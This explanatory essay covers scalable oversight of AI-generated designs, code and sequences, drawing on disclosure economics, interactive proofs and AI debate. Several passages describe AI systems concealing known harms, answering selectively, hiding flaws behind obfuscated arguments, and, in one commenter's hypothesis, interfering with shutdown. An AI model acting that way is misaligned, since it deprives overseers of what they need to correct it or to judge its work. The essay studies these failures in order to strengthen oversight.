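# Questioning AI-generated designs, code and biological sequences before acting on them

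## The problem: deciding on an artifact whose effects cannot be read from it

An artifact is anything an AI system produces for people to build, run or make in a laboratory, such as a design for a machine or circuit, a computer program, or a biological sequence (a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or a protein). Someone has to decide whether to accept the artifact, and the natural first step is to read it.

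Artifacts are often opaque, meaning that the people deciding on them cannot predict their effects by inspecting them. A reviewer can read a program's text, but the program's behaviour depends on its inputs and the software around it. What a machine does over its life depends on physics, wear and how its owners use it. A reader can learn very little from the letters of a biological sequence about what the molecule will do in a cell. A hidden effect is a consequence of using an artifact that matters to the decision but is not apparent from the artifact or its description.

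One remedy is to question the AI that made the artifact, or to have other AIs and other people question its work. Researchers classify most such methods as scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. Evidence about these methods comes mainly from theory and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, and no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

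### The fusion generator scenario

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A user asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The user builds the generator, finds that it works as promised, and posts the plans online. The user never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. Other people eventually work this out from the plans, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

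Nothing in the story malfunctions. The model does what the user requested and would have answered honestly if asked about the danger. The user also tests the generator, but the test measures how much power it produces, so it doesn't reveal that the same design has a second, dangerous use. Wentworth adds that sharing information is irreversible, so nobody can withdraw the plans once someone discovers the danger.

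Some commenters doubted the details, pointing out for instance that a bomb-maker also needs materials and a great deal of electricity. Those doubts are about fusion in garages and don't change the structure of the story, in which an artifact meets its specification but nobody mentions a fact that would have changed the decision.

### Not known, not asked, or concealed

An effect can stay hidden because the AI does not know of it, because the AI knows and nobody asks, or because the AI knows and conceals it. "Knows" can mean just that the model would produce the information under some prompt, which need not imply anything about an inner life. In the fusion generator case, nobody asked, and a better question would have been enough. If the AI does not know of the effect, it has no answer to give, although a question may prompt it to work out something it had not considered. If the AI is concealing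 the effect, it will answer even the right question falsely or evasively, so the people deciding need a check that does not rely on its good faith.

Wentworth returned to the subject two years later in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022). A commenter there, leogao, similarly sorted catastrophic plans into those whose harm the AI intends, those whose harm it foresees but does not care about, and those whose harm it does not foresee. He also noticed that questioning can push an AI from one of these situations into another. If the AI expects people to shut it down once they learn what its plan will do, it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown, or to prefer plans whose harm it cannot foresee so that it has nothing to report.

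The cases are hard to tell apart from outside, as recent tests of medical advice show. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of clinical answers, one model appeared to know too little to help either a patient or a physician. Anthropic's Opus gave a psychiatrist, but not a layperson, a schedule for coming off a drug in steps, so ignorance cannot explain the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned blank answers to 90% of the physician's versions of an insulin question and to none of the layperson's. Although this pattern resembles deliberate withholding, 85 of the model's 86 blank answers had hit the cap on output length. Omissions also tend to leave no trace. An audit of 540 responses found no hedging, refusal or other omission mechanism in 329, yet 98 of those missed at least one action that the same audit classed as critical.

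A party with a stake in the outcome can conceal facts through selective answering, which means giving true or plausible answers while leaving out facts that would change the decision. It may find this safer than lying. Even a complete set of true facts can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence shapes how people interpret it, so an overseer may verify the right claim and still adopt the interpretation the AI chose.

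### Can safety rest on asking?

Wentworth concluded from the scenario that a system is not safe if its safety depends on a human asking the right questions. He compared AI with a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. That is tolerable for a saw because anyone can see how it might hurt them. Powerful AI is valuable for problems too complicated for people, where the dangers are likely to be hard to see too. Some saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and he wanted AI designers to build in something comparable. He conceded that designers would still have to ask at least some of the right questions, but they would ask once, whereas users would have to ask every time.

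Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found this too strong. He suspected that accident rates have been falling for at least the last few centuries, as people learned how accidents happen and took more care with dangerous technology. Programmers already use tools such as debuggers, which help to locate faults, and type systems, which reject certain mistakes before a program runs, and large companies delegate. Shah saw no reason why people could not keep using such methods with AI, and he expected advanced AI to help. He accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought it fine to rely on humans for part of it in the short term.

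Wentworth and Shah described their disagreement in terms of dice. For Wentworth, people roll the dice once if the designer handles a problem, but at every use if it is left to users. If each use independently carries a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* uses unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% after a thousand uses. Shah hoped that the rate of rolling would fall roughly exponentially. If people start at *r* rolls a year and the rate decays at *c* per year, the total over all time is *r*/*c*, which is finite, so the chance of never having a disaster stays above zero.

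Which picture fits depends on whether people can see their mistakes and recover from them. When a program crashes in testing, programmers learn something and little harm is done. The harm from leaded petrol, an example from Wentworth's later essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, took much longer to recognize. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and no laboratory trial would have exposed the harm, because the trial would have had to run for decades and at large scale. With the fusion generator, people might first learn of the danger when someone makes a weapon from it. Shah's record of improvement is real evidence for artifacts like the program, but rather weak evidence for the others.

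One commenter on the 2020 essay suggested letting only the designers of such a model use it. Another replied that a small, well-meaning group could just as easily ask for the generator without thinking of the bomb. A third proposal was for the AI to keep talking with the user until it was clear that the user understood and approved of the consequences for society.

In the johnswentworth thread, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggested simply asking the AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed. The person asking would not need to have thought of bombs. Shlegeris argued that many misaligned AIs would find such questions easy well before they were powerful enough to be dangerous, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. If he is right, general questions address most of the effects that nobody thought to ask about,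 and the main remaining problem is that the AI may conceal what it knows.

Wentworth gave three reasons for doubt:

- Nobody would ask, since organisations of more than ten people are dysfunctional by default. Shlegeris disagreed, as did another commenter, Ramana Kumar, and this is the weakest of the three.
- Nobody knows how to train a model to turn the literal meaning of a question into a query to its own picture of the world and then report the result. GPT-3, the 2020 model he used as an example, would have produced whatever text was likely to follow such a question on the internet. Developers have since trained models to answer questions, but Wentworth expected the general failure to outlast GPT-3. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge".
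- People do not know what to ask, and a general question does not rescue them. Asking whether people will be happy with the outcome leaves room for effects that they would never notice but would hate if they did.

Shlegeris answered the second point by saying that a model that answers questions well, as judged by human graders, would have to be thinking about deception to be dangerous. Their disagreement is about whether a capable model trained to answer questions will by default connect a question to what it knows. Experiments can address this, at least for existing models.

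The commenter William_S suggested a way to train an AI on the general question. The AI would critique the proposed action and be rewarded when the critique leaves the human unhappy with the likely outcome. He noted two problems. The AI may learn to write a damning critique of anything, after which people stop listening, or the real consequences may be too complicated to explain in a critique that earns the reward. Some further procedure would then have to separate sound critiques from unsound ones, and he mentioned debate as one option.

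A commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* raised a different objection. Suppose the user does ask about the bomb, and the AI replies that the design is safe and gives reasons. The commenter wrote that asking the right question does not help if the user cannot evaluate those reasons. Wentworth agreed that this would be enough to cause failure, and his essay gives the example of a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. To the lord, the process looks like a ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the stranger see distant places. The lord lacks the background to tell which is right, and hearing the two AIs argue does not give him that background. He could try the recipe, but he would then be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no grounds to trust.

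Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most sweeping version of this claim in a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain searches options that they do not, and that its outputs take effect through a world they only partly understand. People therefore cannot tell by inspection whether the consequences will be good. If they could foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI that made it would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. His example is an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the full design, that person could not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics that nobody yet knew.

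Yudkowsky argues persuasively that people can't tell what an artifact will do by inspecting it, or whether all the consequences will be good. His argument is weaker on narrower questions. For example, the thirteenth-century visitor can't explain the air conditioner but can check whether it blows cold air by holding a hand in front of it.

### The main protocols

The methods for questioning an artifact involve a respondent and a judge. The respondent, usually the artifact's maker, answers the questions. The judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, uses the answers to decide whether to accept the artifact.

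In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters often assign the answer, and in some studies they assign a wrong one half the time to see whether the judge notices. In open consultancy, the AI defends an answer it chose itself. This is close to an ordinary user questioning a chatbot about its own work, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats it as the baseline that a more elaborate protocol should beat.

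Debate adds a second AI, and the two argue opposing sides before the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that each debater would expose what the other got wrong or left out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a known obstacle: a debater can sometimes produce, with little computation, a dishonest argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute.

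Cross-examination means questioning a respondent about its earlier statements to expose errors, gaps or contradictions. It can be part of a consultancy or a debate, and lawyers practised it long before AI existed.

A critic is a second AI that examines the artifact itself and reports any flaws, or that it found none. Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make an artifact or a model fail, or to find its flaws, before it is used. In a design review, engineers other than the designer check a design against its requirements and question the designer before work proceeds. Code inspection is the equivalent for software.

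### Asking, testing and proving

Questioning the maker produces statements about the artifact, while testing produces observations of it, such as what happens when someone runs the program, builds a prototype or measures what a protein does. The main advantage of testing is that an observation does not depend on the maker's honesty. But a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try and had time to wait for, so passing one, as the fusion generator did, does not show what the artifact will do under other conditions.

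A proof can cover every case at once. For some claims about programs and mathematics, an AI can supply a formal proof, and a proof assistant (a program that checks each step mechanically) can confirm it no matter who wrote it. The proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down, under the assumptions they wrote down. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim that people cared about. For example, it is hard to imagine a usable formal statement of "nobody can turn this into a weapon".

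Questioning has the widest reach of the three methods because a person can ask about anything, including effects that no one has specified or tested. However, the answers are the weakest evidence. A model's explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, so Zhang and colleagues focus on whether a person can check the explanation's claims. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI describes as free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one of them at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/*J*. With a hundred requirements and a single conflict, that is only one chance in a hundred, but the AI's answers cannot lower it, and repeated checks raise the chance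 of finding the conflict. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence in their scheme, though they can help the organiser decide where to look next.

The fusion scenario calls for questions of that more modest kind. If the model's output had included a warning that its generator could become a bomb, the user could have asked a physicist to check that claim before posting the plans.

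## Why a questioned party may leave things out: the theory of disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a self-interested party will tell someone who must act on the information. Their models usually feature a seller and a buyer, or a manager and investors, but the roles match those of a respondent and a judge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into two branches. In one, the informed party can say anything, true or false, without penalty. In the other, it can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the other side can verify what it states.

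### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that can be made freely and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

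Suppose an artifact's harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge wants an accurate estimate, and the respondent wants the estimate to be 0.1 below the truth. If the judge believed exact figures, the respondent would understate the harm by 0.1. But the judge can trust two vague messages, "low" for harms under 0.7 and "high" for the rest. The judge estimates 0.35 on hearing "low" and 0.85 on hearing "high". A respondent with a harm of exactly 0.7 wants an estimate of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. With a smaller harm the respondent prefers "low", and with a larger one it prefers "high", so it always picks the accurate message. The judge still learns little, since "low" covers 70% of cases. If the respondent wants the estimate to be 0.25 or more below the truth, no message carries any information.

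A respondent that only wants acceptance has interests even further from the judge's. It would send the message that produces the lowest estimate of harm, whatever the actual harm, so the judge would learn nothing from it.

### Why provable facts come out

The result changes if the respondent can prove what it says. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box with an exact number, a minimum number or nothing, but any label must be true because the buyer can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

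Economists call this process unravelling. For example, suppose an artifact's harm is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the respondent wants the judge's estimate to be as low as possible. The respondent always has proof of the true figure and can either show it or stay silent.

1. If every respondent stayed silent, silence would tell the judge nothing, and the estimate would be the average of the four figures, 1.5. A respondent with a harm of 0 or 1 would do better to show its proof.
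2. Once those respondents speak, silence means a harm of 2 or 3, and the estimate rises to 2.5. A respondent with a harm of 2 would now do better to show its proof.
3. That leaves only the worst case, so the judge reads silence as 3. The respondent with a harm of 3 gains nothing by keeping quiet, and the judge ends up with the truth every time.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, in which a salesman who may conceal any of several facts about a product, but not misreport them, reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision. His short proof carries over to the harm example. A respondent whose harm was overestimated would prove the true figure, so the judge's estimates are never too high. A rational judge's estimates are also right on average. With no overestimates to offset them, there can be no underestimates either, so every estimate is right.

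Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only *k* of *N* facts. He found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This suspicion keeps the buyer from overrating products on average. However, two products with the same *k* best facts will look identical even if one has a terrible flaw among the unreported facts. This version seems closer to the position of someone judging a complicated artifact, about which an AI could make thousands of true statements.

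### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom acknowledged that his main result rests on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify both the product information and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the number of facts random and something the buyer cannot check, but left that for others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later work took up the paper's explanation that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

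Suppose now that the respondent in the harm example has proof only half the time, however large or small the harm, and that the judge cannot tell when it does. A respondent without proof has to stay silent.

1. If nobody disclosed, the judge would again estimate 1.5, so respondents who can prove a harm of 0 or 1 do so.
2. The silent respondents are then of two kinds. Half of all respondents have no proof, and their average harm is 1.5. Another quarter have proof of a harm of 2 or 3, and their average is 2.5.
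3. The judge's estimate after silence is therefore (½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 2.5) ÷ ¾, or about 1.83.
4. A respondent with proof of a harm of 2 compares 2 with 1.83 and stays silent. So does one with a harm of 3. A respondent with a harm of 1 still prefers to show its proof, so nobody wants to change course and the unravelling stops.

The judge's estimate of 1.83 is correct on average for silent respondents, yet both of the serious harms, 2 and 3, stay hidden. If the judge accepts any artifact with an estimate below 2, every silent respondent's artifact gets through, including the quarter of all artifacts whose respondents could have proved a harm of 2 or 3. Rejecting every silent respondent's artifact would stop all the serious harms, but it would also turn away the quarter of all artifacts whose harm is only 0 or 1 and whose respondents had no way to show it.

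Making proof more common increases disclosure only up to a point. When respondents have proof more than two-thirds of the time, those with a harm of 2 begin to disclose. Those with a harm of 3, the worst case, stay silent unless respondents always have proof. Even if respondents have proof 90% of the time, the judge estimates a silent respondent's harm at about 2.54, so those with a harm of 3 still do better by staying silent.

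It also helps if the judge can sometimes find out whether the respondent had anything to disclose. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who may learn whether a firm has received information, and finds that the firm discloses worse news as they become more likely to learn this. In the harm example, suppose that proof is again available half the time and that the judge has a chance *q* of learning whether the respondent had it, perhaps from a laboratory notebook. If the judge discovers that the respondent withheld proof, the judge estimates the harm at 2.5 instead of 1.83. Once *q* exceeds one in four, a respondent with a harm of 2 does better on average by disclosing it. A respondent with a harm of 3 still hides it unless discovery is certain.

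### Adding a rival

The judge could also hear from a critic who wants the estimate of harm to be high and has the same proof as the respondent. If the judge would draw the wrong conclusion from silence, one of the two gains by correcting it. The respondent offers the proof when the harm is low and the critic offers it when the harm is high, so the judge doesn't need to reason about silence at all. Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute to Paul Milgrom and John Roberts the general point that everything is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

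Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated judge who knows the subject and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because the judge's suspicion of silence can be enough to bring the information out. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, but it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

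People deciding whether to act on an opaque artifact are, almost by definition, poorly informed about it, so much depends on how opposed the rivals' interests are. Two AIs arguing over which of two designs is better have no reason to mention a flaw that both designs share. If the rival is a copy of the respondent and also gains from acceptance, the judge is no better off than with the respondent alone. Even a critic with opposed interests may have proof only half the time, in which case the serious harms come out in half of the cases, compared with none when the respondent is alone.

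*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that even when competition between debaters produces a correct verdict, a debater can still choose which truths to present. Unlike the economic models of disclosure, theorems about debate include conditions on what the judge can check and how much computation each side needs.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

The results on provable facts depend on a judge who draws the right conclusion from silence, unless a fully opposed rival has the same proof. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Since everyone knew that the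 sender had the number, the theory predicts full unravelling, with receivers reading silence as a 1.

Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld a number, unless they were repeatedly told what the withheld numbers were. The experimenters also asked senders how they expected receivers to react. These expectations were accurate on average, and senders who withheld more were acting on them. Withholding therefore looks like a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting.

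In the harm example, a judge who treats silence as uninformative estimates 1.5. Respondents with a harm of 2 or 3 then stay silent even when they are certain to have proof, and their true average is 2.5. A trusting judge can therefore prevent unravelling even without the uncertainty that Dye introduced. Feedback may also be of little help with artifacts, because a hidden effect may take years to appear and the judge may never learn that the maker knew about it.

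Later experiments have mostly found the same weakness. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) tried giving the game a realistic context and letting participants consult, but unravelling remained incomplete in every version and receivers were about as naive as before. *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure* (2024) calls it a common observation that senders with bad news exploit receivers who are not suspicious enough.

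*Information unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) reports an exception. The experiment varied whether participants decided simultaneously or essentially in sequence, and whether disclosure cost much or little. Disclosure was virtually complete when decisions were sequential and the cost was low. Both conditions reduce the number of steps people have to reason through, which suggests that failures to disclose fully come partly from how demanding the reasoning is.

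Other experiments have moved closer to the situation of a judge questioning an AI about an artifact:

- In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They revealed more bad news, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two. Receivers were in fact no more suspicious than before. Senders who had understood this could have hidden more.
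- Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and it usually paid, because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them. Receivers understood that senders were using complexity to hide bad news, but this didn't protect them.
- In *When Public Signals Backfire*, receivers also saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers guessed higher after silence. The signal could leave receivers less informed than if they had never seen it.

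The public-signal result is relevant to testing because a successful trial is a favourable public signal, like the fusion generator's power output in Wentworth's story. If people judging artifacts behave like the receivers in that result, a good test result could make them less worried about what the maker has not mentioned, including effects the test did not measure.

### Which assumptions fit an AI

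Training can lead an AI to withhold facts, much as a commission leads a salesman to. Developers often train models on ratings from people or from other models. If raters prefer reassuring answers, training will tend to reinforce whatever reassures them, which may include leaving out bad news. This can happen without the model intending to conceal anything. Raters can penalise only what they notice, and omissions are usually harder to notice than errors, so rewarding approval will probably discourage false statements more than selective answering. Developers can counter this by rewarding models for honestly reporting their own failings.

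How far such pressures shape a given model's answers has to be tested, but silence would be no easier to interpret if the model had no self-interest. Unravelling works because respondents with good news are eager to prove it, which makes silence look bad. A model that has no stake in the verdict might leave out good and bad news alike, for unrelated reasons. In *IatroBench*, for example, nearly all the blank medical answers had hit a length limit, so a judge would have been wrong to read each one as an admission of the worst.

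Proof is a bigger obstacle. The seller of apples can prove good news because the buyer can count the apples. For most artifacts, good news is the absence of any serious hidden effect, which a maker can rarely prove, except for narrow properties of programs that a formal proof can cover. Unravelling then fails at its first step, because the makers of harmless artifacts cannot distinguish themselves from the others. Bad news is often much easier to prove. For example, anyone who can run a program can confirm that a particular input crashes it. This is a good reason to want a critic whose interests oppose the maker's, since the critic needs to demonstrate only one flaw.

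Grossman limited his argument to claims that people can check easily. In one of his examples, a doctor could not explain his contribution to the study of ulcers without giving the patient something like four years of medical school. If the doctor says instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, the claim is too vague to verify. Grossman's other example of an uncheckable claim is that a product will "make the buyer happy". Shlegeris proposes asking an AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of its action, which invites the same kind of answer. The answer may well be true, but it is cheap talk to a judge who cannot check it.

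When buyers cannot verify quality, Grossman's solution was a warranty against something they can observe later, such as a car breaking down. Buyers in his model take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is misleading them. A company could offer a similar warranty on its AI's designs. This would suit a machine that either runs or doesn't, but it would do little about harms that take decades to recognise, as with leaded petrol, or that no payment could put right.

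Finally, as in the situation Dye described, the respondent may not know of the effect, and the judge usually cannot tell whether it does. The AI may also influence how much it knows, because an AI that designs an artifact may choose which tests to run on it. Economists' simplest models instead take the respondent's evidence as given. The worry leogao raised about plans whose harm the AI cannot foresee applies here too. Test records can show that the AI had a particular result and did not report it, much like the notebook in the harm example, but they reveal much less about what it could have worked out from its training alone.

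## What questioning can guarantee: results from interactive proofs

Economists who study disclosure predict what a self-interested respondent will reveal. Since 1985, computer scientists have studied a harder case, in which the respondent may say anything and the judge must still reach the right verdict. Their main tool is the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover (the respondent) tries to convince a much weaker verifier (the judge) that a claim is true.

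Such a procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, always or with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most some small probability, whatever the prover says. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Soundness matters most to anyone worried about concealment, because it holds whether or not the prover is honest. It does require a check with a known probability of rejecting false claims.

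### How many checks are enough

The simplest check of this kind is a random spot check. Suppose an AI claims that its artifact meets every requirement on a fixed list, and the judge checks requirements drawn at random. If the artifact fails 10% of the requirements, a single draw misses the problem 90% of the time, and 29 draws all miss it with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, however long the list is.

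Rare faults are much harder to catch. If exactly one requirement in a list of 1,000 fails, the judge must check 950 different, randomly chosen requirements to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, or make 2,995 checks if the random draws can repeat. A hidden effect may well be a single overlooked property among thousands of harmless ones.

In some claims, any error spreads widely enough that a few checks can find it. In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a test for a claimed matrix product. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The judge fills a column *t* with random zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *t* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If *C* is right, the two always agree.

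If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two results disagree at least half the time. A wrong entry is multiplied by one digit of *t*. With the other digits held fixed, switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero for both values of the digit, so the results differ for at least one of them. Ten rounds with fresh random columns so miss a wrong product at most once in 1,024 times, however large the tables are.

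Theorists can build this kind of spreading into many other problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one example, the PCP theorem, which applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A prover can encode a solution so that reading just three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of exposing a false one. But the theorem requires a mathematically precise definition of a correct solution. It fails in general when correctness depends on consulting a black box, such as a person's judgment of whether a contract clause is fair.

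### A judge who makes mistakes

Classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the person may make mistakes when checking, and even an honest AI may answer a fair question inadequately.

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each check has an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass it, allowing for human error, and each pass divides the score by that limit. If the person will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, they accept the claim when the score reaches a threshold of 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. They reject it if any check fails or if time runs out before the score reaches the threshold. When each check catches a false claim half the time and the person makes no mistakes, every pass doubles the score, so five passes are enough to reach 20.

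Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the chance of accepting a false claim within the chosen limit, even if the AI adapts its answers as it goes. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the AI answers adequately and the probability that the person then checks correctly. If both probabilities are 99% in every round, the guarantee is about 90% after five rounds but only about 50% after 35. Adding checks to catch more false claims therefore also increases the risk of rejecting a true one.

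The two requirements can leave very little choice in how to check a claim. In one of their examples, a person reviewing the product of two 20-by-20 matrices must accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. Under the reliabilities they assume, five rounds of Freivalds' test meet both targets, at 3.3% and 91%. Four rounds can't guarantee the 5% limit on false claims, and with six the guarantee for true claims drops below 90%. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but it misses the first target because they assume that a person gets such a long calculation right only about 94% of the time.

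Results are worse for their conference schedule, where an organiser checks randomly drawn requirements against fixed records. With 100 requirements and an organiser who gets 90% of checks right, the schedule must pass 332 checks to be accepted. By then, a conflict-free schedule's guaranteed chance of acceptance is practically zero. If the organiser draws a random requirement in only one round out of five, and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well find conflicts, but nobody knows how likely that is, so passing them adds nothing to the guarantee. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far more sensible.

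The human reliabilities in these examples are assumptions that nobody has yet tested on people. Zhang and colleagues did run simulations in which one AI questioned another freely, without prescribed checks or a threshold. On a set of very hard exam questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6 and let through unchanged 32% of its wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, did better, letting through 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Free questioning can evidently help, but how much depends on the questioner, and it comes with no guarantee.

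### Two provers instead of one

Adding a second AI changes what a weak judge can decide. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AIs take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper describes as an empirical question.

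Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could not settle alone. Suppose one AI, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are in the lower half. If she correctly answers 15, she is committed to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob then asks her to split the upper half in the same way, and after each split her count must be too high for at least one of the parts, which Bob picks for the next split. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one more split.

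Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe which answers a judge can check with help from AI. A judge who checks one AI's proposed solution can judge answers correctly for problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can do so for problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real AI systems to reach all of PSPACE.

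But Bob must be able to count the primes himself, because he has to know which half contains the error. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption for the honest debater. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

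Their strongest results use cross-examination, in a narrower sense than a lawyer's. The debaters and the judge can question separate copies of each AI that cannot communicate, so a dishonest debater has to keep its story consistent without knowing what its other copies have answered. The basic protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out her whole computation, including every point where she relies on a human judgment.
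2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. In one example, an AI reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and states a 3/4 probability that a person would find the study clearly flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that one study, and the first AI wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

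When people's judgments vary like this, small errors can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore also requires a limit on how much small shifts in those judgments can change the conclusion, and the number of judgments needed grows with the square of that limit.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a debate is about a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a computation of about a billion steps, that is 33 bits, of which 30 identify the step Bob disputes and three give that step's result and its two inputs. However, the result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and it only helps if Bob can find the faulty step.

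### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a debater may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. They had been testing debate with people arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument in which each step looked plausible, and the opponent knew that something was wrong but could not tell where. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

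Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from number theory. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that it is not prime. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To refute her, Bob must say which range contains one, which would mean factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Alice therefore wins, even though both debaters know that her argument is false.

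Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The 2025 protocol is meant to keep debates short. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them instead of having to name the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. Alice scores only if Bob's probabilities turn out to be wrong in the direction she predicted.

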